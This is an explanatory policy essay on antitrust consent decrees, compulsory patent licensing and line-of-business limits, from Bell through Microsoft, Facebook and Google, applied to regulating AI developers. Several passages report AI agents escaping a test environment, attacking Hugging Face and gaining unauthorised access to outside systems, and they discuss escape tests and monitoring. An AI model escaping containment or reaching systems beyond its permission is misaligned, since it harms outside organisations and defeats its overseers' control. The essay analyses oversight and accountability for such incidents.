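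Greene then supervised the decree until 1996. It barred the seven new regional companies from long-distance service, equipment manufacturing and information services. To get a waiver to enter one of these markets, a company had to show that there was no substantial possibility that it could use its local monopoly to impede competition there.

A request went first to the Justice Department, which consulted interested companies and made a recommendation. Greene then heard objections and ruled, and the losing side could appeal. The regional companies filed hundreds of requests. The earliest took months, but by the early 1990s one could take several years. Competitors had good reason to object even to harmless ventures, because each month of delay kept another company out of their market.

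The ban on information services, such as electronic databases, lasted even longer. In 1987 the Justice Department recommended lifting most of the restrictions, and Greene refused. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit ordered him to reconsider the information services ban under a more lenient standard. Greene lifted it in 1991 but made clear that he did so against his own judgment.

Greene was responsible for only part of the delay, since many requests spent longer at the Justice Department than in court. Some caution was also reasonable, because the local companies still had the same kind of monopoly that AT&T had used against MCI. But Greene was making decisions about an entire industry with only a few law clerks, while the FCC had a large expert staff and regulated many of the same companies.

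Congress took years to replace the decree. The House Judiciary Committee reported two bills to supersede it, the *Antitrust Reform Act of 1992* (1992) in August 1992 and the *Antitrust and Communications Reform Act of 1994* (1994) in June 1994. The Telecommunications Act replaced the decree in 1996. It let the FCC decide when a regional company could offer long-distance service, but required the agency to give substantial weight to the attorney general's views on competition.

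### Technical experts at Microsoft, assessors at Facebook

Later settlements tried to make up for judges' lack of expertise. A second Microsoft suit ended in 2002 with a decree that, among other things, required the company to license the protocols Windows computers used to communicate with servers. Competitors needed accurate documentation of these protocols to build servers that worked with Windows. Microsoft paid for a technical committee of three software experts, supported by their own engineers. The committee had access to Microsoft's source code, records and staff, but the government could not use the committee's findings as evidence in court.

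The committee's engineers tested the documentation against working software and found many errors. By 2006 Microsoft had begun rewriting much of it and had agreed to a two-year extension of that part of the decree. The court later extended the rest, and the decree expired in May 2011, three and a half years late. The monitoring succeeded in finding the errors, but Microsoft took most of a decade to correct them.

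The FTC had less success with Facebook. In 2012 it settled charges that the company had deceived users about their privacy. Facebook had to run a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to review it every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the two years to February 2017 and found the programme's controls effective. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The transfer affected up to 87 million people.

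In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a much stricter order. It had to create a privacy committee of independent directors, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter. Before these terms, nobody senior had been personally responsible. Comparison with Microsoft suggests that the assessments were also weak, because Facebook's assessor mainly checked that the company had procedures and relied heavily on what its managers said about them, whereas Microsoft's monitors tested the product. An AI monitor who only read a developer's safety policies might have the same weakness.

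### The Google search judgment

The most recent large test of this kind of monitoring is a judgment that Google did not agree to. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. He later rejected a forced sale of the Chrome browser and told the parties to draft a joint judgment, but they submitted two competing versions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's 95-page *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) gives the reasons for choosing between them.

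The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December, limits Google's default-placement deals to one year. Google keeps its algorithms and trained models, but must supply qualified competitors with data from its search index and some of the user data it uses to rank results, at no more than marginal cost. It must also let them show its search results to their own users under five-year licences. They can use these results for up to 40% of their American queries in the first year, and the cap then declines so that they have to build their own search engines.

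Chatbots had little to do with the case when the government filed it in 2020. By the time Mehta chose remedies, they were competing with search engines, and he wanted to stop Google from using its power in search to win the chatbot market too. Google therefore cannot make phone manufacturers install its Gemini app in return for a licence to its app store. The government wanted to cover every product that uses generative AI, which would have included features of Gmail and Photos. Mehta limited the rules to products that mainly answer questions on a wide range of topics. This was sensible in 2025, but an agent that mainly carries out tasks might later fall outside the definition.

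To qualify for the data, a competitor must meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete. Google wanted competitors to requalify every year, while the government preferred to investigate a competitor only when there was reason for suspicion. Mehta sided with Google because an audit might discover misuse only after the damage was done. The same argument supports yearly checks on customers who use an AI developer's restricted models.

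A technical committee advises the government, which enforces the judgment. The committee's work includes recommending data-security standards, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. Mehta left several other details for later, including how often Google must share user data and how quickly the 40% limit falls. Google has since complained that the government's demands go beyond the remedies ruling, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

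Both sides have also appealed. Google disputes the finding that it broke the law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The enforcers want to stop it from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, which Mehta allowed (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides had jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the complaint. It is still uncertain which terms will survive.

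### OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware

State attorneys general have already obtained something close to a decree from a frontier developer. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business, which its nonprofit parent controlled, into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have opposed the plan in court. California's Rob Bonta investigated for a year and a half and held "extensive negotiations" with the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

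The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out OpenAI's commitments. The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. When the directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before certain major changes, such as a change of control, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar duty to give notice and requires at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the safety committee's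 chair, to stay off the company's board.

The power to halt a release goes further than anything in the Microsoft or Google orders. Enforcement is much weaker, because OpenAI's memorandum with California is an agreement that no judge has entered as a judgment. If OpenAI broke it, the state would have to sue in San Francisco and win an order before it could ask a judge to hold the company in contempt. The memorandum lists no penalties. It lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the corporate changes that require notice, not to test a model.

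The early results are mixed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, reports that the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and that its questions had delayed others. This is good evidence that the committee has influence. But by September 2026 Kolter was still the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and the one-year deadline for adding a second was approaching. The coalition also found no public sign that the committee, whose members work part-time, had dedicated staff.

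In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to an evaluation on 27 June but decided they did not need to stop it. Nobody outside the company knows what OpenAI told the safety committee before the attack. The attack also shows that controlling releases is not enough, because the models did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them.

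### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had them under control. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

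*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, the state's right to regular meetings did little to help it get detailed records. Now that the case is in court, a judge can order OpenAI to produce them.

Both sides have reasons to settle. An open lawsuit could put investors off OpenAI's planned share listing, as could a trial that exposed the company's internal messages. Settling would spare California from having to persuade a court of the novel claim that an AI test can be a public nuisance. How much California gets from a settlement will depend on how strong its evidence looks, as it did for Baxter in 1981.

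A useful decree would be specific enough to enforce. It could require OpenAI to run monitoring systems during every test of a dangerous capability and to report any escape from a test environment within, say, three days. Independent engineers could try to break out of the test environments and inspect the logs, much as Microsoft's monitors tested its documentation. Their findings should be usable in court, unlike those of Microsoft's monitors.

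The decree would also need its own penalties. California law allows a fine of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an unfair-competition injunction, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A single breach lasting a year would therefore cost up to about $2.2 million, roughly what OpenAI takes in every half-hour. The state could seek more by counting each incident separately, but much larger fines agreed in the decree would be simpler and deter violations better.

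Because the Tunney Act does not apply, the public might not see the terms until a judge signs them. Bonta could still publish a draft and invite comments. Competitors would certainly look for loopholes, and outside engineers might notice one the lawyers missed.

### A settlement with one company

A decree would bind only OpenAI. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although it considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. If OpenAI had to slow its testing while the others did not, it would be at a competitive disadvantage, and some dangerous work might move to a less careful company. A regulator could avoid this by setting the same rule for every company, whereas a prosecutor must first find a plausible violation at each one, which usually means waiting for something to go wrong.

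National security concerns could also weaken the decree's terms, as they did for AT&T. Bonta answers to California's voters and should find it easier than Brownell did to resist the Pentagon. But state lawyers know less about military uses of AI than federal officials do, and they could not easily tell whether a Pentagon warning was honest or a favour to a supplier.

The most serious problem is probably that decrees are slow to modify. Greene's waivers could take several years, while the leading AI developers now replace their best models every few months. A decree could partly avoid this by fixing the required result, such as no unauthorised access to outside computers, and letting a technical committee update the tests each year. OpenAI could appeal to the judge if it thought a new test unreasonable, but would have to follow the test in the meantime. It would also have to recertify each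 year that its safeguards worked on its current models, including unreleased ones, so that the decree continued to protect the public as models changed after 2026.

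## Compulsory licensing of patents and the transfer of know-how

A consent decree binds only the company that signs it, but it can benefit many others. The 1956 decree did little to reduce Bell's control over telephone equipment, but it used compulsory licensing to give almost every other American company free use of Bell's existing patents. A compulsory licence requires a patent owner to let others use an invention, either free or at a set royalty.

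A compulsory patent licence may be worth little without know-how, the practical knowledge that is needed to use an invention but is not disclosed in its patent. Economists have studied licences granted with and without know-how. The difference matters for AI because AI companies keep most of the valuable knowledge secret.

### Bell's patents after 1956

Before the decree, Bell charged licensees 1% to 6% of their selling price, and less if they offered their own patents in exchange. The 7,820 patents freed in 1956 made up 1.3% of all American patents then in force. More than half were mainly useful outside telephony, because Bell Labs had done so much basic research and war work.

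Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. An inventor who builds on a patented invention has to cite it, even if the licence is free. They compared each Bell patent with others from the same year and field that had been cited equally often before the government sued in 1949. They used only patents published before the lawsuit, in case the suit had changed what Bell chose to patent. They found matches for 4,533 of these Bell patents, with 70,180 patents in the comparison group. If free licences made no difference, both groups should have kept being cited at the same rate.

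Until 1954, other companies cited Bell's patents about as often as expected. From 1955 to 1960, each patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies instead of the expected 0.115, an increase of 17%. Across all 7,820 patents, that amounts to more than 900 additional citations over the period. The increase began a year before the decree, perhaps because *The New York Times* reported in May 1955 that Bell and the government were negotiating.

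Most of the increase came from individual inventors and small companies that had only recently begun to patent. Their citations rose by 32%, while everyone else's rose by about 6%. This is probably because large companies could trade their own patents for Bell's, whereas start-ups had nothing Bell wanted.

Four large companies provide a check on this result. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and International Telephone & Telegraph already exchanged patents with Bell, so the decree gave them nothing new, and their citations to Bell's patents did not rise. Watzinger and colleagues infer that Bell's fields had not simply become more popular. However, large, established companies in general barely responded to the decree, which weakens this check. If Bell's fields had become more popular among start-ups, these four companies' citations might still not have risen.

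Almost none of the additional citations came from patents on telephone equipment. A competitor could now make Bell's telephones, but the Bell operating companies still bought only from Western Electric. Stanley Barnes of the antitrust division had expected this in May 1954, when he called licensing at reasonable rates "only good window dressing". In the published version of the study (2020), Watzinger and colleagues again found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

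The evidence that the increase lasted comes from a different comparison, between narrow fields of technology that had a freed Bell patent and similar fields that did not. In the first five years, patenting by other companies rose by about 25% in the first group relative to the second, and the gap kept growing after the Bell patents had expired. This evidence seems less reliable than the matched comparison because the gap began to widen in 1953, before anyone could have expected free licences, so some of these fields were probably growing quickly anyway.

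Citations also have limits as a measure of innovation. Patent examiners add some of them, so a citation does not always mean that the inventor used the earlier work. Citation counts miss inventions that companies keep secret, and a product nobody bought can add as much to the count as a successful hearing aid. Watzinger and colleagues tried to allow for differences in value by using stock-market estimates of what patents in each field were worth. They valued the additional patents at up to $5.7 billion, but this assumes that inventors would have produced none of them without the free licences. Citation counts also don't subtract anything for harm. That hardly matters for most of Bell's patents, but it would matter a great deal for a technology that could help someone build a weapon.

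Bell kept inventing after its consent decree imposed compulsory licensing, contrary to the usual objection that a company will stop if it has to share the results. Its laboratories' staff grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, though more of its patents concerned telecommunications, the only business the decree allowed. But telephone customers paid for much of this research, and Bell could still charge reasonable royalties on new patents. A frontier AI developer that relies on investors might react quite differently.

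From the first half of 1955, Bell's pending patents took noticeably longer to be granted than other companies' did, which suggests that Bell was delaying them past the decree's cut-off date so that they could earn royalties. An AI law that covered only methods developed before a certain date would encourage companies to use the same tactic.

### The transistor licences of 1952

In 1952, four years before the decree, Bell offered licences to its patents on the transistor, its most famous invention, for $25,000 as an advance on royalties. It charged makers of hearing aids no royalties. That April, over 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium where Bell's engineers taught them how transistors worked and how to manufacture them. The books Bell published based on the symposium became known as "Ma Bell's cookbook".

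Bell did this voluntarily, but the antitrust suit was pending, and its managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices. Some of its engineers also hoped to learn from what other companies did with the device. Jack Kilby, later a co-inventor of the integrated circuit, was among those who attended. Sony, then a small, struggling company, took a licence soon afterwards and built a pocket radio that sold over 1.5 million units.

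Licensing had a much larger effect on citations to the transistor patents than on citations to Bell's other patents. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) matched 72 transistor patents with similar patents owned by other companies. After 1952, citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135% of the comparison group's average, and a large share of the new citations came from other fields of technology. The same comparison for the 1956 decree, excluding the transistor, showed an increase of about 17%, nearly all of it in the same field as the original patent. AI has uses in at least as many fields as the transistor, so access to it may also matter more than access to most inventions.

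Companies that had attended a symposium increased their citations about sixfold relative to the comparison group's average. These were probably the companies already most interested in transistors, so the teaching probably does not explain the whole increase. Two-thirds of the additional citations came from companies that had not attended, and Nagler and colleagues conclude that the patents and the books were enough for many of them. But engineers also change jobs and talk to each other, so some of what Bell taught in April 1952 must have reached people who did not attend.

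The 1956 decree reduced transistor royalties to zero, and citations did not rise any further. Nagler and colleagues take this to mean that the right to a licence mattered more than its price. This is convincing for low royalties, since the rate was already down to 2%, but less so for high ones. Bell had cut the rate from 5% to 2% in 1953, the year citations began to rise, so nobody can separate the effect of that cut from the effect of the licences.

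The researchers concede that hardly any other patents resemble those on the transistor, so a fair comparison is hard to find. They tried to address this by comparing how often different industries cited the same transistor patents. Citations jumped in every industry except telecommunications, where Bell still controlled the market. The researchers also can't tell whether the licences led to more inventions or only to earlier ones, though for a technology as useful as the transistor, getting inventions even a few years earlier would have been worth a lot.

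### German chemical patents after the First World War

American chemical companies received licenses to patents confiscated during the First World War, but no instruction in how to use the inventions. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917 and extended it a year later to confiscate all enemy-owned patents. Germany then led the world in organic chemistry, and German companies had received 70% of American patents on synthetic organic compounds in the first decade of the twentieth century. Between 1919 and 1926, the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of the confiscated patents to American companies at less than the market price.

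Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields, 336 of which contained at least one licensed patent. Patenting by American inventors grew about 20% more in those fields than in the others. American companies had chosen which patents to license, so they might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. To test this, Moser and Voena looked at French inventors, who could not get the licences, and found no similar increase in their American patents.

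The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, partly because the patents left out many of the details needed to use them. In a 1923 court case, Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, tried to make the gout drug cinchophen from a confiscated patent and failed. The German company BASF had patented the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air. According to Moser and Voena, BASF described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail in its patents but avoided disclosing which catalysts to use or how to prepare them. American companies needed almost a decade to reproduce the process.

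Licensees gradually learned from experience what the patents left out. A licence held by DuPont increased the company's later patenting about four times as much as a licence held by another company, presumably because DuPont's chemists learned by making the product.

By contrast, citations to the transistor patents jumped within a year or so of Bell's symposia. Teaching probably explains part of the jump, but American electronics companies were also much closer to Bell's technical level than American chemical companies were to that of their German counterparts. Most AI developers outside the leading three are perhaps more like the electronics companies, since they already know how to train a good model.

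Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017), in *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation*, found that invention in Germany increased by 28% in fields where the United States had taken Germans' American patents and licensed them to American companies. Some of the new patents were of low quality, but high-quality patents also rose by 17%. Competition from the American licensees may have forced German companies to invent more.

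That is encouraging, but these companies had lost exclusive rights in only one foreign market. They still had their German patents, and their best catalysts were still secret. An AI company that had to give competitors its weights and training methods would lose far more of its advantage.

### The aircraft patent pool of 1917

The government can sometimes get patents licensed just by threatening to take them. The Wright brothers' patent of 1906 covered their system for balancing and steering an aeroplane, and a federal appeals court interpreted it broadly in 1914. Glenn Curtiss, their main competitor, also owned important patents, so other manufacturers faced demands from both. In March 1917, a month before the United States entered the war, Congress gave the army and navy $1 million to buy or condemn basic aircraft patents.

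The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a government body, then helped arrange a deal. In July the manufacturers formed an association whose members could use one another's patents. Members paid $200 for each aircraft they built, and most of that money went to the Wright and Curtiss companies.

Historians still disagree about whether the pool helped. In the traditional account, the patents had crippled the industry. Nagler and colleagues quote Robert Merges and Richard Nelson, who wrote in 1990 that the Wright patent "significantly held back the pace of aircraft development in the United States". In 2015, Ron Katznelson and John Howells called this a myth, arguing that the patents had not stopped other companies from building aircraft and that the government, almost the only buyer, used the pool to get the inventions cheaply.

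American factories built thousands of aircraft in 1918 after building very few before the war, but the government had also started ordering thousands, so production figures don't show which account is right. Either way, the threat to condemn the patents got results within a few months, while the Bell antitrust suit took seven years.

The pool may have done harm later. In 1972 the Justice Department sued to dissolve it, alleging that members had little reason to compete in research when they had to share the results. A consent decree ended the pool in 1975. A pool of AI training methods would raise the same concern.

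### Existing powers to license patents

American law contains several narrow powers of this kind. Section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code lets the federal government and its contractors use any patented invention without permission. The owner cannot stop them but can sue the government for reasonable compensation.

The Clean Air Act lets a court order a licence when a company needs a patented technology to meet certain emission limits. The company must have no reasonable alternative, and the lack of a licence must threaten competition. Courts have hardly used this power, but it is a useful precedent because it connects the licence to a public safety standard.

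The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 created "march-in rights" over inventions made with federal money. If the owner fails to put such an invention to use, or cannot meet a health or safety need, the agency that paid for the research can make the owner license it to others. No agency used this power in the act's first forty years. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also allowed compulsory licensing of important nuclear patents, but only if the owner had applied for the patent before September 1979, so that provision now has almost no effect.

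None of these laws would make a developer hand over a model. Section 1498 protects the government when it uses an invention it already understands, but doesn't require the owner to explain how the invention works. The other three laws don't cover anything a developer hasn't patented.

### What AI developers could be made to share

Patents have done little to keep competitors out of AI. Google has held an American patent on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, since 2019, yet its competitors built their models on that design. The leading developers protect themselves mainly through secrecy and speed. A law that copied the 1956 decree word for word would therefore give a start-up very little. To have a similar effect, a law would have to cover what developers keep secret.

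| What the developer shares | Main benefit | Main risk | Whether the state can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Others can run and adapt the model without paying to train it | Users remove the safeguards; thieves have more copies to steal | No |
| Training methods | Others can build their own strong models | More companies, and perhaps governments, reach dangerous capabilities | No |
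| Training data | New developers save years of collecting | Breaches of privacy and copyright | Only by withholding updates |
| Evaluation tools | Small developers can test properly, and results become comparable | Some tests contain dangerous knowledge; developers may train on the answers | Partly, by writing new tests |
| Safety techniques | Accidents and misuse become less likely at every company | Attackers learn how the defences work | No, but most would do little harm |

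Sharing weights would have the most immediate effect. A competitor with a copy could offer the same model the next day, without spending the billions of dollars that training may cost. But the competitor would have only a finished product and, like the American chemists with their German patents, might not know how to make the next model.

The main argument against sharing weights is that nobody can take them back. If a company breaks the terms of a patent licence, a court can order it to stop making the product, and the patent owner can usually see whether it has obeyed. A court could also order a company to delete its copy of a model, but the company could hide a copy on a few disks, and that copy would work just as well. The developer could limit this risk by running the model on its own computers, letting competitors use it from there, and cutting off anyone who misused it. Requiring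 this would impose a duty to serve customers but would not transfer much knowledge.

An exception for old models would have little benefit, because the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Releasing an older closed model's weights would also add little danger once anyone can download an equally capable model. Academic researchers might still learn something from a retired frontier model, but a developer could give them access without publishing the weights.

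Training methods are the closest equivalent of Bell's know-how. They would help competitors for longer than a single set of weights, since a company that learns a better method can use it on its next model too. For the same reason, sharing them would spread dangerous capabilities more widely and might speed up the race between developers. The government would find it hard to confine a method to approved companies. Texas Instruments got much of its transistor expertise by hiring Gordon Teal from Bell Labs, and AI researchers also move between companies. California, where many of them work, does not enforce most agreements barring employees from joining a competitor.

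Some know-how will therefore spread without any licence, so a government should expect only modest gains from compulsory sharing of methods. The companies that benefit most might be those that cannot afford to hire the researchers, but many of them could not afford the computing power to use the methods either. Licensing Bell's patents had little effect in telephone equipment because competitors had no customers, and a start-up with the best training method but no chips would be in a similar position.

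Training data is hard to share because the developer often does not own it. Much of it is other people's writing, pictures and conversations, and permission to train on a text doesn't necessarily include permission to pass it on. Google already has to sell some of its search data to approved competitors. Search data quickly goes out of date, so the court can weaken a licensee's position by ending the supply. This would have less effect with textbooks or solved mathematical problems, which stay useful much longer.

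Evaluation tools would be easier to share. A test of whether a model can escape from a secure computer is expensive to design, and a small developer may not have the experts to do it well. If several companies used the same test, outsiders could also compare the results. But a developer that had the questions could train its model to pass the test, so a public body would have to withhold some questions and run that part itself. It would also have to keep tests of biological knowledge secret, since the correct answers might help someone make a weapon.

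### Trade secrets and compensation

The Constitution limits what the government can make a company share without payment. The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), is about pesticides. To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit test data on its effects on people and the environment. Monsanto had spent over $23.6 million on such data. Congress let the EPA use one company's data to assess a competitor's product, and disclose much of that data to the public. Monsanto argued that this took its property.

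The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, and that disclosing it can destroy its value. Whether the government had to pay depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so using or disclosing data from those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it knew the new rules and had accepted them in order to sell its pesticides. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could only ask for compensation, not block the law.

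On this reasoning, Congress could require developers to share safety information about future models as a condition of releasing them, and would probably owe them no compensation. Forcing them to disclose existing secrets would cost the government more, especially if officials had promised to keep those secrets confidential. The weights of a leading model might cost the most, because they are among the main assets of companies worth over a trillion dollars and publishing them would destroy most of their value as secrets.

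The Court narrowed the *Monsanto* principle in 2015 in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*. The government had argued that raisin growers gave up part of their crop in exchange for permission to sell the rest. The Court replied that selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property, and distinguished raisins from dangerous chemicals. AI developers would no doubt argue that their models are ordinary products too. A sharing duty would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it covered only models that had shown dangerous capabilities in tests.

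A consent decree largely avoids the problem of takings claims because the company agrees to share its patents and know-how. After signing the 1956 decree, AT&T had little basis for claiming that the government had taken its property. A law requiring such sharing would reach every AI developer, but Congress would have to plan for compensation claims.

The pesticide law provides a way to set the price. A company that tests a new active ingredient gets ten years of exclusive use of its data. For several years after that, a competitor can rely on the data if it offers to pay, and an arbitrator decides how much if the two cannot agree. The law generally keeps manufacturing processes secret and limits what data can be disclosed to foreign pesticide makers. It therefore separates knowledge about whether a product is safe from knowledge about how to make it. An AI law would need to do roughly the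 same, but ten years of exclusive use would be far too long.

### Sharing only safety and security methods

A narrower duty to share know-how would cover methods for preventing misuse, containing models during tests and protecting weights from theft. The case for sharing these methods is stronger than for sharing training methods, because the public gains when any developer uses them. For example, a careless company's agent could break into a hospital's computers even if another company knew how to prevent it.

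Developers voluntarily share some of this work and publish a good deal of it. But they have reasons to hold back the rest, since reliable safeguards attract business customers and a full account of a failure can help a plaintiff. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, other developers needed to know exactly how the agents had escaped. By November OpenAI was a defendant, and its lawyers would have been right to worry about every technical detail it disclosed.

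A duty could therefore treat failures and solutions differently. A developer would report a dangerous flaw to its competitors within days, free of charge, if their systems might have it too. The law could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, while letting them prove the same facts from the developer's records. Without that protection, the duty would encourage developers to report as little as possible.

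The Clean Air Act is a better model than the 1956 decree for licensing safety methods. A regulator would set a standard, such as requiring test environments from which agents cannot reach the internet. A developer that could not meet the standard without another company's method could apply for a licence at a reasonable fee. The fee would preserve some reward for safety research, and Bell's experience with the transistor suggests that a low royalty would not deter many companies.

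The standard matters more than the licence. Companies sought licences for the transistor because they expected to make money from it, but many safety methods cost money to run and make the product slower or cause it to refuse requests from paying customers. A competitor might accept a free licence for such a method and never use it. Unless the law also requires developers to meet the standard, sharing would mostly help those that already wanted to be careful.

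Teaching would be at least as important as documents. A written description of a monitoring system may leave out how its engineers chose the thresholds or what they do about false alarms, much as BASF's patents left out the catalyst. Bell held a meeting for engineers working on military projects in September 1951, several months before the symposium for private companies. An AI regulator could similarly treat sensitive details separately, with closed sessions on protecting weights for developers with vetted staff and open sessions on methods that would be of little use to an attacker. Officials should attend, at least to make sure that competitors do not discuss prices.

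The regulator would still find it difficult to decide what counts as a safety method, as would a commission that let developers earn a return on safety spending. Tools that reveal how a model reasons, for instance, might help engineers find a hidden flaw or build a more capable model. If the regulator included all such methods, the duty to share would extend to much of the developers' core technology. If it excluded them all, the duty would cover little beyond filters, monitoring and computer security.

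The regulator could sensibly begin with that short list. These methods can usually be separated from the model, and a competitor that learned how to build a better test environment would not get much closer to the frontier. For methods that improve both safety and capability, the regulator could require a licence only when a developer had failed the standard and had no other way to meet it. An arbitrator could then set a higher fee.

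Sharing could also make the industry too uniform. If every developer used the same filter to block questions about biological weapons, someone who found a way around it could use that method on every model. The regulator should therefore specify how well a safeguard has to work and let developers choose or invent their own. The licensed method should be available to any developer that cannot produce a safeguard that meets the standard.

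## Limits on lines of business and the break-up of Bell

Free patents helped competing makers of telephone equipment little, because the Bell operating companies kept buying from Western Electric. The US government tried two stronger remedies on Bell. A line-of-business restriction bars a company from entering named markets, and a divestiture turns parts of a company into independent firms. Both can prevent foreclosure, in which a company controls something its competitors need and uses it to keep them out of a neighbouring market.

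### Why a price cap encourages foreclosure

A monopolist does not always gain by excluding competitors. Suppose every household will pay up to $30 a month for telephone service, which requires a line that costs $10 and a telephone that costs $5. If nobody regulates the price of the line, the telephone company can let other firms sell telephones for $5, charge $25 for the line and earn $15. If it shuts those firms out, it can charge $30 for the line and telephone together and still earn $15. It would gain from a competitor that could make the telephone for $4, because it could then charge $26 for the line.

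A price cap changes this. If a commission limits the price of the line to $12, the company earns only $2 while other firms sell telephones. If the company excludes those firms, it can charge $18 for a telephone that costs $5, which brings its total profit, including the $2 from the line, back to $15.

| Company's monthly profit per household | Competing telephones | Competitors excluded |
|---|---|---|
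| No price cap | $15 | $15 |
| Line capped at $12 | $2 | $15 |

With the cap and competing telephones, a household pays $17 a month. If the company excludes its competitors, the household pays $30, as it would have without the cap.

Bell had less freedom than this imaginary company, because commissions also controlled what it charged subscribers for telephones. But they found it hard to check the prices that Western Electric charged the operating companies, which passed them on to subscribers. Watzinger and Schnitzer call Bell's incentive to exclude competitors debatable, since the FCC was supposed to prevent such conduct. William Baxter, who ran the government's case in 1981, was convinced that regulation created the incentive.

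### Confinement to telecommunications

The 1956 decree limited AT&T to regulated communications services and Western Electric to making the kinds of equipment those services used, though both could still work for the government. These limits stopped Bell from using its telephone profits to take over other industries. They probably also made the free patents more valuable, because a start-up outside telecommunications knew that Bell would not compete with it.

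The restriction did not help Bell's competitors in telecommunications. Bell could stay in local networks, equipment and long-distance service, so it could still use its local networks to protect the other two businesses.

Computing was the most important business that the decree closed to Bell. Bell Labs had built one of the first transistor computers for the Air Force in 1954, and from 1965 Bell installed telephone exchanges that were in effect large computers. AT&T could put such machines into its network but could not sell them to a bank. The decree may have deprived customers of a strong competitor to IBM, which dominated the industry. AT&T lost heavily when it began selling computers in 1984. It bought the computer maker NCR for more than $7 billion in 1991 and spun it off five years later. These later losses don't settle how well Bell would have done in the 1950s, when it had a technical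 lead and the industry was new.

The decree also affected software. In 1969 Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie of Bell Labs began writing Unix, an operating system, the program that manages a computer's basic functions. AT&T's lawyers believed the company could not go into the software business, so it licensed Unix without advertising, technical support or a promise to fix errors. In the mid-1970s a university paid about $150 for a licence and other organisations about $20,000. Licensees received the source code, the version of a program that people can read and change.

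Since AT&T offered no help, users corrected the errors themselves and exchanged their improvements. The University of California, Berkeley, distributed its own version and added the internet's communication protocols to it in the early 1980s. AT&T tightened its terms as Unix became more valuable. After the break-up freed the company to sell software, it marketed Unix commercially and raised its fees. A licence issued in 1979 had already stopped universities from teaching with the source code, so Andrew Tanenbaum, a professor in Amsterdam, wrote a small substitute called Minix. Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, was using Minix when he began writing Linux in 1991.

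Unix is a good argument for confining a company to certain lines of business, but telephone customers had already paid for the laboratory where it was written, so AT&T lost little by licensing it cheaply. If Congress barred OpenAI from selling coding tools, OpenAI would be more likely to stop developing them than to give them away, because it has no equivalent of telephone revenue to cover the cost.

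### The line between communications and data processing

Limiting a company to certain lines of business requires someone to decide what falls within them. By the mid-1960s, customers were using telephone lines to reach distant computers, and the telephone network was becoming computerised. The FCC spent more than two decades on the resulting problem in three proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries.

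In the first Computer Inquiry, which ended in 1971, the FCC decided to regulate communications but not data processing. Many services combined the two, so it classified them case by case according to their main purpose. This soon proved unworkable. In 1976 AT&T wanted to offer a terminal that could store and edit data before sending it. The FCC's staff rejected the terminal as data processing, but the commissioners overruled them.

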